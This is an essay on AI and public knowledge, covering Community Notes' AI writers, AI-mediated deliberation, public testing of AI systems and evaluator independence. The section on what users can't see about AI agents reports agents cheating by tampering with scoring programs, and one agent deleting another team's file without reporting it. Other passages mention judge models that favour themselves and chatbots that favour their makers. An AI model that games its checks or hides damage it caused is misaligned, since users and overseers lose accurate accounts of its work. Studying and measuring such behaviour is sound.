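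### Whether people still add new knowledge

Much of the information in AI systems comes from people who worked something out and wrote it down. Suppose it takes a programmer 10 units of effort to fix a new kind of software bug. The fix is worth 12 to her, and when she posts it online, it is worth 1 to each of 30 other programmers. She gains 2, and the others gain 30 in total. If an AI assistant gives her a free fix worth 8, she will take it, because she gains 8 instead of 2. But then she posts nothing, so the others lose that 30 unless the assistant can help them too.

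*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own situation, and they gain both through the same effort. AI advice replaces the effort people would make to understand their own situation, so they also produce less general knowledge. That makes the remaining effort less rewarding, and people cut back further. If the AI is accurate enough and people reduce their effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though every user was right to take the advice at the time. Making the AI more accurate can therefore leave society worse off.

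Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that the first step has begun. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to AI instead. People also read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines show that people contribute less in public, but not how much knowledge has been lost, because many of the missing posts might have repeated questions that somebody had already answered.

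The collapse is far less certain. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it happens in the model only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results about stability. In real communities, older people can pass on what they know even when younger people make less effort to learn it.

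The strongest reply is that AI can produce shared knowledge as well as use it up. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI systems already help scientists design new proteins. An AI that fixes a new bug could also publish the solution for everyone. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate useful data in their model, knowledge no longer falls to zero, although it can still fall a long way if AI can't fully replace what people contribute. The outcome then depends on the subject, because an AI system can test a bug fix by running the code, but it can't find out how patients react to a new supplement unless somebody observes them and reports it.

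One proposed remedy, described in the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Under such a cap, patients would get worse medical advice now in return for a benefit that depends on an untested model. A less drastic remedy is to improve how people collect and share what they learn, which always helps in the same model. For example, the programmer who let her AI assistant fix the bug could still have it post the solution once she has checked that it works.

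## Crowd ratings and group deliberation as checks on AI

Public corrections from people or AI systems only help if readers can tell the good ones from the bad. In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteers rate one another's corrections, and since September 2025 they have also rated corrections by AI systems. They judge one correction at a time, so they never have to decide which AI source to trust in general.

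### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers on X write short notes, usually with sources, on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called *bridging*.

If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp would decide. Instead, it uses a formula from *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that takes its title from the system's original name. The formula predicts the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

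μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is high when a note suits the rater's side. The note's score is *i*ₙ, its appeal after the algorithm has allowed for everything else. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, as X doesn't ask about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these inferred viewpoints closely match political leaning.

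Suppose 80 left-leaning volunteers (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 right-leaning ones (*f*ᵤ = +1) rate two notes. The volunteers are all equally generous, and μ is 0.2.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Average of all 100 ratings | Slant (*f*ₙ) | Score (*i*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Note A has the higher average rating, but the formula attributes much of its popularity to its slant. X shows only notes that score above 0.4, so it shows B and hides A.

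The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, which mostly affects notes with few ratings. A note needs about ten ratings before X can show it, and most notes never get a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025; later updated with data to June 2026) found that 9.4% of notes were rated helpful and 87.1% were still waiting for more ratings.

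### How AI came to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement and let outside developers run AI writers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that owns X, so they have an interest in the program's success.

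A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes. Nearly all the links in the notes must work, very few of the notes may be abusive, and a prediction model must classify enough of them as similar to notes that people find helpful. These checks don't establish whether a note is true, or even whether the linked page supports it.

After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its *hit rate*, the share of its recent notes that people rated helpful minus the share they rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Few AI sources have a track record that directly limits how much they can publish. But the hit rate measures whether raters found the notes helpful, which may differ from whether the notes were true.

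The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the company's model Grok. Its developers trained parts of it on notes that people had found helpful. It filters its drafts by predicting how people will rate them, and deletes a note if the first few ratings suggest it will fail. This resembles the training on approval that makes chatbots sycophantic, but a note needs approval from both sides, so flattering one isn't enough. The writer could still learn to sound convincing to everyone even when it is wrong, and volunteers who don't open the links might not notice.

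In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that Grok drafts these notes and revises them in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

### Whether AI writes better notes than people

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The two projects seem to disagree about who does better:

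| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown, all notes (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Shown, one AI writer and people on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated helpful, among notes with a verdict (R Street Institute) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict (R Street Institute) | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per note shown (R Street Institute) | 304 | 908 |

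The first row overstates how well AI writers did compared with humans. In about 18% of the human notes, the writer argues that a post is not misleading, and X never shows such notes to the public. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to at most 10.8%. AI writers also worked only on posts that users had already flagged, which were more likely to need a note.

The second row is unfair to AI, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note usually came first, so the typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18).

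Left-leaning and politically neutral raters scored Li and Bakker's AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01. Raters tended to think the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources. The AI notes had a larger advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The chatbots that Full Fact tested were also weak at judging AI-generated pictures and videos.

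None of these comparisons measured accuracy. A note counts as a success if people rate it helpful, so the results are evidence that AI can write notes people accept, but only indirect evidence that the notes are accurate.

### Speed and coverage

AI can draft a note within minutes, but people still have to rate it, which is probably why R Street Institute found almost no difference in the time to a verdict. Delay matters because most posts spread early. Miller and colleagues cite research in which a note cut later reposts by 46%. At that rate, a note prevents 23% of the reposts a post would otherwise get if it appears after half of them, and 41% if it appears after a tenth.

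X has since given AI writers with good records earlier access to posts. In June 2026, a tenth of the posts in the largest feed were less than about nine minutes old when they arrived, although the median age was about three hours. Of the posts for which both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first on 60%.

AI has also extended coverage to more posts. Miller and colleagues found that in June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note written by a person, while 30% had none written by an AI. Volunteers can reject bad AI notes, but if Grok tends to miss a certain kind of post, people have to notice those posts and write the notes themselves.

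### Whether people are still taking part

Community Notes needs many raters, but a few people write many of the notes. About 605,000 people are active in a typical month, and about 40,000 of them write notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the most productive 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024. New authors also leave sooner than they used to. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

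AI may be one reason people write fewer notes on X. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that submissions dropped substantially around the time X launched its Grok bot in March 2025, perhaps because people asked Grok instead. But the R Street Institute found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month after AI writers arrived.

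Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, just before AI writers arrived. But the Community Writer alone produced 52% of helpful notes in June. If its share was the same in September, everyone else produced at most 0.48 × 1.86 = 89% as many notes as people had a year earlier. AI would then have added many notes while human notes fell by at least a tenth. The decline could have other causes, since volunteers were already leaving.

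A few AI accounts now write many of the Community Notes that readers see. Soon after AI writers arrived, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight of them wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied that people clearly value these notes.

People's ratings are now the scarcer resource. In June the Community Writer's notes used 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of helpful notes, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as other writers did. This efficiency matters if the system is to grow, for instance to cover the whole web, as Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests. But volunteers provide little check on a note written by Grok if they ask Grok whether it is right.

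### When agreement is evidence of truth

Notes that raters on both sides approve are often accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. This is encouraging, because COVID-19 divided people politically and the volunteers weren't chosen for their medical knowledge. But the study predates AI writers, and the 97% alone doesn't show how much the ratings helped. If 95% of rejected notes were also accurate, the ratings contributed little. Notes also often rely on professional fact-checkers, so much of their accuracy may come from the fact-checkers' work.

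Requiring agreement across political sides can hide a true note that embarrasses one of them. R Street Institute describes notes that dozens of people have rated, most of them favourably, but that X doesn't show because the support came mainly from one political side. A note pointing out that most economists reject the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves could easily get such one-sided ratings if the left liked it and the right didn't. X would then hide it, however good its sources were.

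Suppose a note criticises a claim popular with one party. The other party approves of 90% of accurate notes and 80% of inaccurate ones, while the party that favours the claim approves of 30% and 5%. If the parties judge independently, both approve of 27% of accurate notes and 4% of inaccurate ones. Approval by both then multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by almost seven. But 73% of accurate notes and 96% of inaccurate ones fail to win both parties' approval, so failure lowers the odds by only about a quarter. Readers therefore have good evidence that a note they see is accurate, but can infer very little about a post from the absence of one.

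Agreement between left and right is not good evidence that a note is accurate if both sides share the same mistake. If many people on both sides believe that a natural supplement can't interact with a prescription drug, they could agree on a note that contradicts a doctor who correctly says it can.

Partisan raters can also distort the results. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found it highly sensitive to raters' political bias, which could hide helpful notes and let through unhelpful ones. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people rate, so it shows the weakness exists but not how often it affects notes on X.

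Glauser cites research in which Grok and Perplexity judged 21–28% of posts true although Community Notes had called them misleading. This disagreement is hard to interpret because the notes or the bots may have been wrong, or both may have been right, since a true statement can still mislead. AI note writers mark missing context as a problem in 80% of the posts they write notes on.

### The Habermas Machine

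People who rate notes don't have to explain themselves or listen to anyone else, whereas people who deliberate exchange reasons and may change their minds. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain to test whether AI could help people deliberate. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

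Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short private opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions in a simulated ranked-choice election to select the best ones. The members then ranked the selected drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

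In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that members liked best. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals and wrote shorter statements, but members still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether the groups became less divided. They scored each group by the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so an evenly split group scored 0 and a unanimous one 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together.

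Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the AI's first statements and 36% in its revised ones, so the AI didn't simply side with the majority. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Again, groups became less divided. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one skipped that stage.

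That omission matters because the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If five people with no medical training discussed whether the woman should keep taking her painkiller, the machine could probably find a statement they all accepted, but that statement could be wrong. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an AI could also give participants reliable information. That would again require a reliable AI source.

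They also warn that a system seeking approval from very large groups might produce bland statements, and that nobody could easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some the AI had made up. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in stages. People could then check whether their own table's statement reflects what they said.

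### Criticism and later experiments

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises endorsement may work against deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role. This is fair, since participants never talk to each other. But giving opinions privately also protects them from pressure to conform, which helps if the aim is to find out what they really think.

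In a letter summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a different worry, that participants may have trusted the AI because they thought it was objective, without understanding its designers' choices. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the group statements. If they approved of the statements partly because the algorithm seemed neutral, they might also approve of statements from a biased mediator that seemed neutral.

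Later evidence is less favourable to AI mediation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities, with or without an AI facilitator. Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.5 either way, and their sense of being heard at 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with it. Ratings this high leave little room for improvement, and an AI that joins a live chat does a different job from the Habermas Machine. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI improves every discussion.

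AI could also change who takes part in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If AI helped run an assembly on how far to trust AI, it could therefore put off many of the sceptics the assembly most needs to hear from.

Organisers cannot solve this with simulated people either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared 100 human groups with AI versions of the same discussions. The AI groups reached full agreement far more often than the human groups, but the share that improved their answers was only modestly higher. Anyone who took the AI groups' unanimity as a sign of accuracy would have been overconfident.

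### Whether people would trust a lay jury

An accurate verdict does little good if half the public rejects whoever delivered it. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans about imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. On average, respondents considered panels of experts more legitimate than panels of ordinary people or a computer algorithm. But Glauser reports that they trusted panels of ordinary people at least as much as experts if the panels were large, had equal numbers from each political side and discussed the content before deciding.

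Features that make people trust a jury don't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, discussion did not make judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI debates. But Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research in which small, diverse groups were about as precise as professional fact-checkers at identifying misinformation. A jury would probably do worse on drug interactions, though, unless it first heard from a pharmacist.

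Some organisations have already asked representative groups about AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a November 2025 discussion among 503 people in India and the United States about how people should use AI agents. Meta organised it with Stanford University and several other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's rules for algorithms that make decisions about people. The organisers compared the participants' views with those of control groups. Both events asked what people want from AI or from the law, rather than which systems give accurate answers.

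Representative groups are well suited to questions of values, and some of those questions affect how experts should test AI sources. A medical chatbot that warns patients more readily will miss fewer dangers but will also tell more people to stop taking a drug that is safe for them. Pharmacists can measure both kinds of error. But how many needless warnings to accept to prevent one damaged kidney is partly a question of values, and the agreement of a large, balanced jury would matter a good deal in answering it.

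## Independent testing, source tracing and legal rules

The woman with the painkiller would have much less to judge if somebody she trusted had already tested her chatbots on questions about medicines. Forethought has sketched several tools that could help, including public tests of AI systems, scores for public figures, records of where claims come from, and notes on misleading web pages. Forethought expects that most people will never look up a test result. But a hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients could use the results, as could a journalist comparing chatbots for thousands of readers.

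### Testing AI systems in public

A calibration test checks whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers given with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. A common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average if it states 70% confidence, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if it states 90%. Because overstating confidence makes the score worse, developers have a reason to make their systems state their real confidence.

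A calibrated source can still be useless. A chatbot that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the correct answers are yes. It would also score 0.25, the same as the overconfident chatbot, even though the overconfident one is right most of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish accuracy alongside calibration.

Forethought proposes measuring bias with *flip tests*, which swap the company, party or client in otherwise identical questions. Evaluators could ask a chatbot whether a privacy complaint against its maker is serious, then ask again with a rival's name in the complaint. If the chatbot calls 55% of complaints against its maker serious and 70% of the same complaints against rivals, it favours its maker by 15 percentage points. Evaluators would need about 160 complaints in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, which is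 easy with software but impractical for an ordinary user. A flip test for sycophancy swaps the user's stated opinion instead.

*Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035, and varied which AI company a post was tagged with. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to give higher probabilities when the tag named their own maker, while Google's Gemini gave lower ones. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length before answering.

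Flip tests work only if the two cases are alike. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 16 models with 1.9 billion data points and gave Google a bias score of +0.82 and PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, −0.59. Some of that difference may be fair, since real companies have different records. A chatbot can pass a flip test by refusing to answer either version. Forethought would therefore also score clarity and penalise hedging that hides a system's position.

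Developers can tune their systems to any test whose questions they know. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and its developer has trained it on the answers to 30% of the test. It scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86%, which beats a chatbot that is right 85% of the time without having been trained on any of the answers. Evaluators can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair, which was one of the complaints about NewsGuard's audit. Evaluators could instead publish each set of questions after using it and write a new set for the next round.

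### What users can't see about AI agents

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks with private questions, and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, it uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The results differ enormously:

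| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, chance could easily explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, but not the gap between the top and bottom rows. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score, since Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

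An ordinary user would struggle to notice any of this. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The user would see free space and a finished job, just as they would with an honest agent. Only the other team would find out, and they might never learn which AI system was responsible.

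The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes work. That is plausible, but an agent can do its tasks honestly and still give wrong answers about kidneys. Gray Swan's separate sycophancy test is closer to what the woman needs, and a test on questions about medicines would be closer still. Gray Swan works in AI security, so it benefits when people worry about unsafe AI.

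### Scoring speakers

Public figures could have scores too. Forethought imagines a browser tool that collects a person's past statements and samples their factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI system then checks the sample against primary sources and later events. A reader might learn that an executive is reliable about sales but overpromises on release dates. Early prototypes exist, and Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, which is cheap if many readers share the result.

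A speaker could raise her score by saying only obvious things. Suppose one economist makes a hundred easy predictions and gets 95 right. Another makes a hundred hard ones and gets 70 right, where most economists would get 50. The first has the higher score, but the second is probably the better person to ask. A fair score would compare each economist with others who answered the same questions. Speakers could also delete failed predictions or make ones too vague to score. Forethought suggests tracking who deletes statements and who says anything interesting, and averaging a vague claim's score over its plausible meanings.

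The tool's operators could cheat as well. If a politician has made 900 true statements and 100 false ones, hostile operators could pick 50 of the false ones and report that she is always wrong. Random sampling prevents this, provided outsiders can check how the operators drew the sample.

On controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources the tool treats as correct. This would make people more willing to use the tool, but it would bring back the problem of judging sources by agreement.

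### Tracing a claim to its evidence

When a source is too new to have a track record, readers can still check where its claims came from. Forethought proposes software that splits a document into claims and traces each one through its citations to the original data. It would flag weak links, such as two pages that cite only each other.

Even careful writers lose accuracy when they copy from one another. If each writer passes on a claim correctly 90% of the time, a claim that goes through four writers stays intact only about 66% of the time. A reader who can go straight to the original avoids the errors introduced by copying. Tracing claims to their sources can also reveal that seven apps recommending a painkiller all run on one model, or that Le Point never published the story about Ukrainian soldiers that Meta AI attributed to it.

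Source tracing shows whether the evidence exists and matches the claim, but not whether the evidence is reliable. Someone who invents a story about a laboratory can also invent the report it cites. Tracing also does little against paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. *Rhetoric highlighting*, proposed by Forethought, might catch some of it by having an AI system mark selective quotation and misleading statistics as people read. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading at 2025 prices, so it makes more sense for a newspaper to check an article once than for each reader to check it separately.

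AI systems can also make their own claims easier to trace. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that a trustworthy AI source should be competent and should make claims in a form that others can test and refute. They also want technical systems that record where information came from. They cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles, so the sources behind a claim increasingly include AI-written text.

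### A World Bank assistant that cites pages and declines questions

The World Bank's assistant AVA already does some of this, using more than 4,000 of the Bank's own reports. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied how over 2,200 people in 116 countries used the assistant in 2025. AVA links each claim to a highlighted passage on a page of a report. If the reports don't support an answer, it tells the user it can't answer, explains why and suggests another question. Several members of the research team work for the World Bank, so they had an interest in AVA's success.

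In interviews with 20 users, 17 rated the citations 5 out of 5 for usefulness and the other three rated them 4. People mostly checked claims that surprised them or contained numbers, and nobody reported finding a citation that didn't match its claim. This is encouraging, but a few checks can't rule out a fairly high error rate. If 14% of citations were wrong, someone who checked 20 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

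Most interviewees also liked that AVA would say "I don't know", which one called half of the answer. Others found it frustrating, including one who called it rude and another who said they would just use Google. A source that admits it has no answer may therefore lose users to one that guesses.

A bigger library can reduce this problem. AVA declined 40–70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, but fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. The Icelandic archive, with about 670 articles, left roughly half of its test questions unanswered.

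In a final survey of 118 users, 82% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. Judging whether users trusted AVA too much or too little would require knowing how often its answers were right. Some of their trust came from the World Bank's reputation, since several users had relied on its reports for years. This fits Levy's argument that people mostly extend trust they already have. Someone who thinks the Bank's reports are one-sided gains little from a link to the exact page.

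AVA's effect on people's work is uncertain. Karnatak and colleagues offered access to a random 80% of those who registered, and people with access reported saving no more time than people on the waiting list. Repeat users did report saving more time than one-time users, but they may have had work that suited AVA better. Only 11% of those offered access completed the final survey, compared with 22% of the waiting list, so even the randomised comparison is weak evidence.

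### Context notes across the web

Tracing helps people who ask where a claim came from, but a note on the claim can reach people who wouldn't ask. Forethought would like to extend X's Community Notes to the rest of the web. An AI system would write a short note, and a second system would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it helpful. The note could then appear before anyone had rated it, and people's ratings would later determine whether it stayed. Forethought estimated the cost at roughly 1 to 10 cents per post, which is negligible per reader for a post with 10,000 readers.

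False alarms are a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose 1% of web pages are misleading in a way that deserves a note, and the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 pages, it would flag 9 misleading ones and about 50 others, so only about 15% of its notes would be justified. Readers would soon ignore the notes. The system would do much better if it looked only at pages that readers had already reported, as AI note writers on X do.

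A note writer could also game the prediction step by learning which wording the second system scores highly, whether or not the note is true. Forethought suggests that predictions should account for who reads a particular site. This could make notes more persuasive to a partisan site's readers, but it could also favour notes that avoid anything those readers would dislike.

### Who judges the evaluators

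All these tools need a judge, and the judge is often another AI system. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this a regress problem, because subtle errors in the first judge may spread to the systems it helps people build or check. Whether the error rate grows depends on how many inherited errors each new judge corrects. Suppose the first judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong, and each successor adds new errors on 1% of verdicts. The error rate falls towards 2% if each successor corrects half the errors it inherits, but rises towards 20% if it corrects only one in twenty.

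AI judges are worst at catching errors they share with the system they are judging. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had models evaluate translations and found that they nearly always favoured their own, by enough to change the rankings. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges also favoured related models more than humans did. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model to be neutral did little to reduce the bias.

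Using judges from other companies helps somewhat. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models with misleading cues, such as a claim that an authority or most people preferred a certain answer. Accuracy ranged from about 51% to 97%, and no model reached 91% on every kind of cue. A second model from the same family was not a sufficient check, and the best outside model depended on the kind of bias. An evaluator therefore must know which bias it is looking for to choose a good judge.

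Human judges face a similar regress. Goldman's novice could ask meta-experts to assess the experts, but then she has to choose the meta-experts. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circle in automated fact-checking. Developers need to know that the flagging process is reliable before they can know that a flagged claim is false, but to know that the process is reliable, they need to know whether the claims it flags are false. Following expert consensus doesn't fully solve this, because experts agree most on the easiest questions, such as whether the Sun is a star, and public arguments are usually about harder ones.

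When answers become easy to check, people can test a judge without having to trust another judge. For example, they can see for themselves whether a predicted eclipse happened or a program ran. Evaluators can then use these results to decide which judges deserve some trust on similar questions.

Other tests don't need an answer key. Suppose a chatbot tells 60% of left-leaning users but only 20% of right-leaning users that a claim is true, and tells the rest that it is false. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size. If the claim is true, the chatbot misinformed 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 60% overall. If it is false, the chatbot misinformed 60% and 20%, or 40% overall. An evaluator can therefore prove that at least 40% of the answers were wrong without knowing whether the claim is true. Finnveden recommends that independent evaluators look for such contradictions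 between audiences. However, a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer would pass this test, so evaluators still need questions with known answers.

### Evaluators from different political sides

For everything such tests can't settle, Finnveden proposes in Forethought's 2024 essay to answer the regress with many technically able institutions that have different political affiliations. They could all check the same AI system, or each could train its own truth-seeking system and see whether the results converge. The aim is for as many people as possible to trust at least one competent evaluator. If 40% of a country trusts only a left-leaning evaluator and another 40% trusts only a right-leaning one, either alone can reach 40% of the public, and together they reach 80% if they publish the same result.

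Evaluators in 2026 fall well short of this. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing groups are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked evaluators at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

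Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety evaluators to what the advocacy group calls the "censorship industry" of the social media era. It points to the evaluators' political views and government ties, which better test methods would not change. These evaluators mostly test for danger, not accuracy, but anyone who tested chatbots for truthfulness would face the same suspicions. This supports Finnveden's case for having evaluators on several sides.

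Some conflicts of interest are financial. The evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It received nothing directly from AI developers and does not let funders control its findings. Readers can take these figures into account, but they can't easily tell how much the money influences Transluce's work.

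The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard for conflicts of interest called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the AI company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or hope to join. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist was still correctly marked "No". Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well as current ones. For example, the general science journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

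Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators may judge a company leniently because they hope it will give them access again. This risk matters less for tests of truthfulness than for tests of dangerous abilities, because anyone can question a public chatbot without its maker's help.

Partisans might not accept results from several evaluators. Suppose a left-leaning evaluator passes 85% of accurate chatbots, but also 60% of inaccurate ones that lean left. A right-leaning evaluator passes 85% of accurate chatbots and only 10% of inaccurate ones that lean left. If a chatbot leans left, approval from the left-leaning evaluator multiplies the odds that it is accurate by 1.4, while approval from the right-leaning one multiplies them by 8.5. The right-leaning evaluator's verdict is more informative, but the chatbot's fans trust that evaluator less. If the two evaluators disagree, each camp will probably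 believe its own, and people will be no better off than with partisan newspapers. Evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing on the questions and scoring before anyone sees the results.

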